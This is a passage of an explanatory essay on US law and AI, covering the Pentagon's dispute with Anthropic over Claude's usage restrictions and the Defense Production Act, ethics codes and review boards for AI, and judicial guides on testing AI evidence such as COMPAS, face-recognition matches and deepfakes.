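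The next attempt was much more forceful. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

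Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

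Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare the day after the meeting, distinguished two demands the government might make. It could insist on the same Claude without the contract's restrictions, or make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safety limits from the model itself. The law treats these demands differently, mainly because retraining looks much more like making a new product.

If the government only wanted different terms, it could argue that the product was unchanged, since the model would have the same weights and abilities. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein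 thought that neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. The court later found that the restrictions were purely contractual, with no technical enforcement, which would probably have helped the government here as well.

Forced retraining would be harder to justify. The government could point out that the DPA defines services to include the development of critical technology. Anthropic could answer that the act doesn't clearly let officials order a new product, and that courts are skeptical when an agency claims vast power based on unclear wording. The company could also raise a free-speech objection, if training choices count as expression. Rozenshtein compared the demand with the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. But the FBI relied on a much more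 general law, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA than the FBI had.

Rozenshtein relies on Baker throughout, including for the point that allocation is almost untested and for the dispute over products a company doesn't normally supply. He goes a little further than Baker on that dispute, citing him for the claim that the text doesn't support the broad view. Baker said the text could be read either way and asked Congress to clarify it.

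Rozenshtein also quotes Baker's remark that merely having a power can be enough "leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Baker was describing how the Biden administration got vaccines made by companies that largely wanted to help. Rozenshtein applies the remark to a threat against Anthropic, which had said no, and suggests that the legal uncertainty might itself be useful to Hegseth. Anthropic still refused the next day.

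### What the government did instead

The court's account of the dispute includes Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) but no DPA order. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Trump invoked the DPA that June, but for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

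Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the same point on August 27, when it ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and broken the procurement law behind the designation. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still telling Amodei in an email about a contract that "we are very close here". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

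On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a different law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. It upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. On November 20, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. In the California case, the government had appealed an earlier order from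 March that blocked the measures, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

Neither case tested the DPA, so no judge has answered Baker's question about new products. Congress hasn't answered it either. The act was due for renewal in 2025, and lawmakers have kept it alive with short extensions, including one in a November 2025 spending law listed by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The latest moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes nothing else in the act. The measure passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports, and became law in early September. Baker had seen the regular renewals as a chance to amend the act, but lawmakers have little time for that when they are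 extending dozens of programs at once to keep the government open.

### Ethics codes, review boards and company policy

Baker's companion paper, *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), deals with the many decisions about AI that no statute covers. It discusses three tools for policymakers: ethics codes, research review boards, and corporate social responsibility. Baker accepts that law has an advantage over all three because it can compel people. But lawmakers may lack the will to act, a problem may fall outside federal authority, or a rigid rule may be a poor fit for a fast-changing technology.

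He criticizes the ethics codes that engineers and scientists have written. The main professional body for electrical engineers asks members to "strive to comply" with ethical design, which he compares to a United Nations resolution calling for "appropriate" action. Most codes aren't binding, and he doubts that they can outweigh an engineering professor's wish to patent or publish first. Binding codes tend to set only the minimum standards that a profession's members could agree on.

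To reduce vagueness, he proposes adding "indicative actions", examples of what following a principle requires. A code that calls for equality might require the training data for a facial recognition system to include a meaningful cross-section of people by gender and race. Earlier systems, trained mainly on images of men, were less accurate for women and minorities. An outsider can check compliance with such a requirement much more easily than with a general promise to be fair. The same method could help with weapons, where one engineer may take "appropriate human control" to mean that a person must approve every shot, while another may think it is enough that a person can switch the weapon off.

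For research, Baker's model is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve certain studies before they start. Federal rules require this review for federally funded research on human subjects, and separate rules cover dangerous biological research. Baker asks whether AI needs a common rule of its own. Researchers might have to submit plans for protecting their work from spies, managing data and reducing bias, and declare which people would be in, on or out of the loop. He suggests considering a stricter standard for high-risk work, such as AI connected to weapons or warning systems. Researchers might then have to show that a project is safe enough to proceed.

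That would catch some problems earlier than a weapons review, while a design is still on paper. But companies do much of the most important AI work, and the federal rule for human subjects applies to them only when they take federal money. Baker suggests that companies consider setting up their own boards, though a board that a company appoints and can dissolve would struggle to stop a profitable project.

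Baker's third tool is corporate social responsibility. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees urged the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and it did. Baker thinks executives have more freedom to define their security responsibilities than people assume, and that employees and customers should have a say alongside shareholders. He also wants companies to decide what it means to be an American corporation, and to talk regularly with the government about privacy, encryption and business with China and Russia. He doesn't assume that responsibility means refusing to work with the military, since patriotism and business interests often coincide for traditional defense firms.

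Anthropic's restrictions are a good test of how much such policies can do. They named two prohibited uses, which made them more specific than most codes, and they were written into contracts, so they bound the customer as well as the company. They also covered a gap of the kind Baker describes. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so permitting "any lawful use" would have allowed too much. The government accepted the restrictions for about two years and gave the company a high-level security clearance during that time. Anthropic then kept to them even though it estimated that doing so could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

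Even so, the restrictions had limited power. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Rozenshtein reported that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. A company whose policy keeps its own model out of a weapon can't prevent the weapon from being built with a competitor's model.

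Hegseth also had a fair point about who should decide, since voters can't remove a technology executive who sets limits on the military. That objection is weaker when a company offers, as Anthropic did, to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Baker's reply to critics of voluntary codes is therefore partly right. A company can restrain itself where the law sets no limits, and its refusal can show lawmakers where the gap is. Rozenshtein wants Congress to fill this gap with rules on military AI, which would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon.

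## AI before the courts

Until Congress writes such rules, many disputes over the government's use of AI will reach judges first. A judge can't postpone a case until lawmakers act, so courts will have to apply the Constitution and statutes written without AI in mind. In *AI for Judges*, Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021) wrote that "the common law of AI cannot wait", meaning law that courts build case by case. The Anthropic dispute fits that prediction, since the California court decided it on free speech, fair process and procurement law.

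### Speech, searches and watchlists

Suppose the FBI uses software to search social media for signs of domestic terrorism. The bureau's own rules forbid an investigation based solely on activity protected by the First Amendment, which covers speech, religion, the press, assembly and petition. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed at causing imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it. Baker and colleagues ask whether the constitutional limits apply when the software flags a post or only when an agent reads it. If they apply only when an agent reads it, the government could scan millions of posts without having to justify the scan.

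The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to intrude where people reasonably expect privacy. But under two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s, people lose that protection for records they hand to a company such as a bank or telephone provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court declined to extend this "third-party doctrine" to 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, because they revealed so much about his life. Baker and colleagues think the ruling may be the beginning of the end for the doctrine, and they cite *The Centaur's Dilemma* in support. They ask how courts would treat cameras with face recognition that could search their own archives and reconstruct five years of someone's movements, which looks very much like the situation in *Carpenter*. But the court said its decision did not cover ordinary security cameras or collection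 for national security, so the ruling is least helpful in the cases closest to the institute's work.

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government takes away someone's liberty. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that the government had to tell people it had barred from flying whether they were on the No Fly List, and why. If software picked the names, officials might have no reasons to give. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the software can document the factors it used, and having a person review its choices. Some courts demand less of the government. In 2021, a federal appeals court rejected a due process claim from travelers whom a watchlist had delayed but not kept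 from traveling.

### Three guides in four years

*AI for Judges* was the first of three guides. It describes judges as gatekeepers who decide what evidence to admit, as guardians of constitutional rights, and as possible consumers of AI in their own decisions on bail or sentencing. It covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) but not chatbots.

The second guide, by Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2023), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, came out less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The publisher was the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. This guide endorses no particular use of AI. It gives judges four questions to answer:

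- How is the AI being used, in court or to inform a judge's decision?
- Does the judge or jury deciding the facts understand its strengths, limits and risks?
- Is it authentic, relevant and reliable, and does its use comply with the Constitution, statutes and rules of evidence?
- Did a person, an algorithm or both make the judicial decision, and is there a record of that?

*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) keeps those questions and adds two judicial roles, overseeing discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and explaining AI to jurors and lawyers. It lists 19 questions about bias, up from 11 in the 2021 brief. It omits most of the brief's analysis of surveillance and watchlists, so a judge with a national security case would benefit from reading the brief too. The guide is a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*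 (2025), which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies produced jointly to explain scientific fields to judges.

The largest addition is on generative AI. Baker and Hobart explain how chatbots build sentences by statistical prediction and warn that they invent facts, including court cases. They report that some federal judges now require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI and confirm that they have checked its output. Baker and Hobart also expect disputes over whether a lawyer who puts confidential material into a chatbot gives up the client's right to keep it private. Their new questions include how often a system makes things up and whether the wording of a prompt biased the answer. The second is especially useful because a party could try many prompts and bring to court only the answer that best helped its case.

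The chapter's glossary, borrowed from the older 2023 guide, still describes all AI in use as "narrow", meaning that it does one kind of task. The main text, however, places chatbots somewhere between narrow and general AI.

The Federal Judicial Center's involvement puts this advice in front of judges, though it doesn't show that they follow it. Practicing lawyers have also noticed the chapter; Dellefave (2026), a litigator at Holland & Knight, wrote a guest post about it for a blog on drug and medical device law.

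### How a judge would test an AI system

A judge following Baker and Hobart would first ask what the developers designed the system to predict. Courts in several states have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that COMPAS's developers had not built it for sentencing. A program that identifies who would benefit from counseling may be a poor guide to how long a prison sentence should be.

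Old or unrepresentative data can skew a system, and so can a detail that stands in for something else. One hiring tool used applicants' choice of web browser as a sign of technical skill and ended up screening people out by age. Stanford scientists built a program that outperformed doctors at finding tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Outside reviewers then found that it gave higher scores to images from portable machines, which hospitals use on patients who are more likely to be ill anyway. The program's accuracy figures alone would not have revealed that it was partly detecting the machine.

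The judge would then ask how often the system errs, in which direction and for whom. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label a Black person a repeat violent offender as to wrongly label a white person a repeat offender. The company behind COMPAS disputed this. Predictions of crime are also hard to check, because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if free.

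Someone also has to explain the system in court, and Baker and colleagues note that this could be anyone from the software engineer to the company's chief executive. In a criminal trial, the choice may raise a constitutional issue. The Sixth Amendment lets defendants confront the witnesses against them, and since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) that right has covered some statements made outside court. The Supreme Court later applied it to certain laboratory reports. A defendant could argue that an AI output is similar to those reports and demand to question the people who built the system, but lower courts have applied *Crawford* inconsistently.

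Finally, the judge applies the rules of evidence. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, a low standard that most AI output easily meets. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value. Rule 403 will probably matter more, since jurors may trust a number simply because a computer produced it.

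Rule 702 governs expert testimony, which must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. To judge a scientific method, federal courts use factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993):

- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether other experts have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it

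When Baker and Hobart drafted their chapter, they knew of no court that had applied these factors to AI. They think judges must apply them to each system and each use, and perhaps again after the software changes, so one leading case could not settle the matter as it largely has for DNA analysis. This approach is sound in principle, but few defendants could afford an expert to examine a system's training data, and allowing a full inquiry every time would amount to adding a second trial to each case.

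### A match among a million faces

In a hypothetical case, a camera records a robber, and police compare the image with photographs of 1,000,000 people. The system wrongly matches 1 in every 100,000 innocent people it checks, which is its false match rate, so the search will produce about 10 false matches.

If the robber is in the database and the system finds him, there are about 11 matches, and each has about a 9 percent chance of being the robber. If the chance that he is in the database is only 50 percent, the figure falls to about 5 percent. A prosecutor might tell the jury that the system is wrong only once in 100,000 times. That would be true of a single comparison, but the police made a million. If they had already suspected one man for other reasons and checked only his photograph, a match would have been strong evidence.

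Other evidence can strengthen the weak match. Suppose phone records place one of the 11 people near the shop at the time, the robber was certainly carrying his phone, and only 1 in 100 innocent people in the database was nearby. On average, phone records would also place 0.1 of the 10 false matches near the shop. The chance that this person is the robber rises to about 91 percent (1 ÷ 1.1).

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for one group of 200,000 people in the database, and 1 in 100,000 for everyone else. The search now yields about 28 false matches, and 20 of them come from that group, which is one-fifth of the database.

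Real searches have the same weakness. The FBI found that its system included the right person 86 percent of the time when it returned at least 50 candidates, so even a successful search listed at least 49 wrong people. Baker and Hobart explain that the system offers possible matches, not an identification. But they sometimes call the 86 percent a "confidence threshold", which could mislead a judge. A threshold is normally the score above which a system reports a match, whereas the FBI's figure measures how often the list of candidates included the right person.

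Applied to the invented robbery, the guides' advice leads to questions like these:

- How many people did the system search, and how many candidates did it return?
- How often does it produce false matches, and how often does it miss the right person, with images as poor as this one?
- Do those rates differ for people of the defendant's race, sex or age?
- Did the developers design and test it for this kind of search?
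- Who picked the defendant from the list, and can that person testify?
- What evidence links the defendant to the robbery apart from the match?

### Fake recordings and machine evidence

Deepfakes raise a different problem, because the party offering a recording may not know or admit that AI made it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. A witness may sincerely vouch for a fake, or a guilty defendant may claim that a real video is fake. Scholars disagree about whether the existing rules are adequate.

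A cryptographic hash, the digital fingerprint that Mittelsteadt proposed for weapons software, can show that nobody altered a file. Baker and Hobart describe eyeWitness to Atrocities, a phone app that calculates a hash when someone takes a picture and records the time and place using signals from satellites and phone towers. A hash can't show whether someone staged the scene, and most recordings that reach court won't have one.

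Since 2017, Rule 902 has let parties authenticate some electronic records with a written certificate instead of a live witness. The certificate must show that the process "produces an accurate result". Showing this is a formality for a photocopier's log, but an AI system's accuracy may be the main question in the case.

Federal rulemakers have proposed a new Rule 707 to deal with part of this problem. The draft they published for comment in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, so a party could no longer avoid the test by leaving the expert out. The proposal would not help much with deepfakes, because it concerns output that a party openly presents as a machine's work.

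### Secret systems and biased investigations

A party can't test an AI system it isn't allowed to examine, and companies treat their algorithms and data as trade secrets. In *Loomis*, the government did not disclose how COMPAS weighed its factors. Baker and Hobart are skeptical of trade-secret claims. Because judges can already issue protective orders, seal records or examine material in private, Baker and Hobart would in most cases make a party either disclose the important facts about its AI or give up using its output. Where a court itself uses an algorithm to help decide someone's liberty, they think the Constitution may require public disclosure or even rule out the tool. An Idaho statute goes further by opening the records behind pretrial risk algorithms to public inspection and barring the algorithms' builders and users from citing trade secrets to block a criminal defendant's discovery.

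Disclosure is harder when the system is classified. The court in *Latif* suggested that the government could provide unclassified summaries or show the reasons to lawyers with security clearances. Both would help, but a summary may omit the relevant flaw, and a cleared lawyer who can't discuss the evidence with the client may never learn of an innocent explanation. Requiring the government to disclose information about a system or lose the use of its output also works only if the government needs that output in court. An agency that uses AI to choose whom to watch may never offer the result as evidence.

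*AI, Bias, and National Security Profiling* (Hobart, 2025) begins with the long American history of official profiling, including the detention of Japanese Americans and the FBI's COINTELPRO operation against civil rights leaders. In the reference manual, Hobart and Baker describe how AI could repeat such bias. If developers train software on a stereotype of a terrorist, it will pick out people who match it. Agents will then look harder at those people and find more that seems suspicious, which makes the software appear to work. The software may also miss dangerous people who don't match the stereotype.

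People would struggle to challenge biased national security AI in court. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Laurie Hobart Publishes "AI, Bias, and National Security Profiling"* lists the obstacles Hobart examines, including precedents on searches, equal protection, speech and due process, and the government's classification of information. She also considers the limits on *Bivens* claims, lawsuits seeking damages from individual federal officials for violating constitutional rights. In an equal protection case, a plaintiff usually has to prove that the government meant to discriminate, which is hard when software has learned on its own to treat a zip code as a sign of race.

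Baker expects courts to work out the law of AI, but they can do so only if someone brings a case, and a traveler repeatedly selected for questioning by software may never find out that software made the selection. This is a stronger argument for the regulation and accountability measures Hobart supports than a general complaint about biased software.
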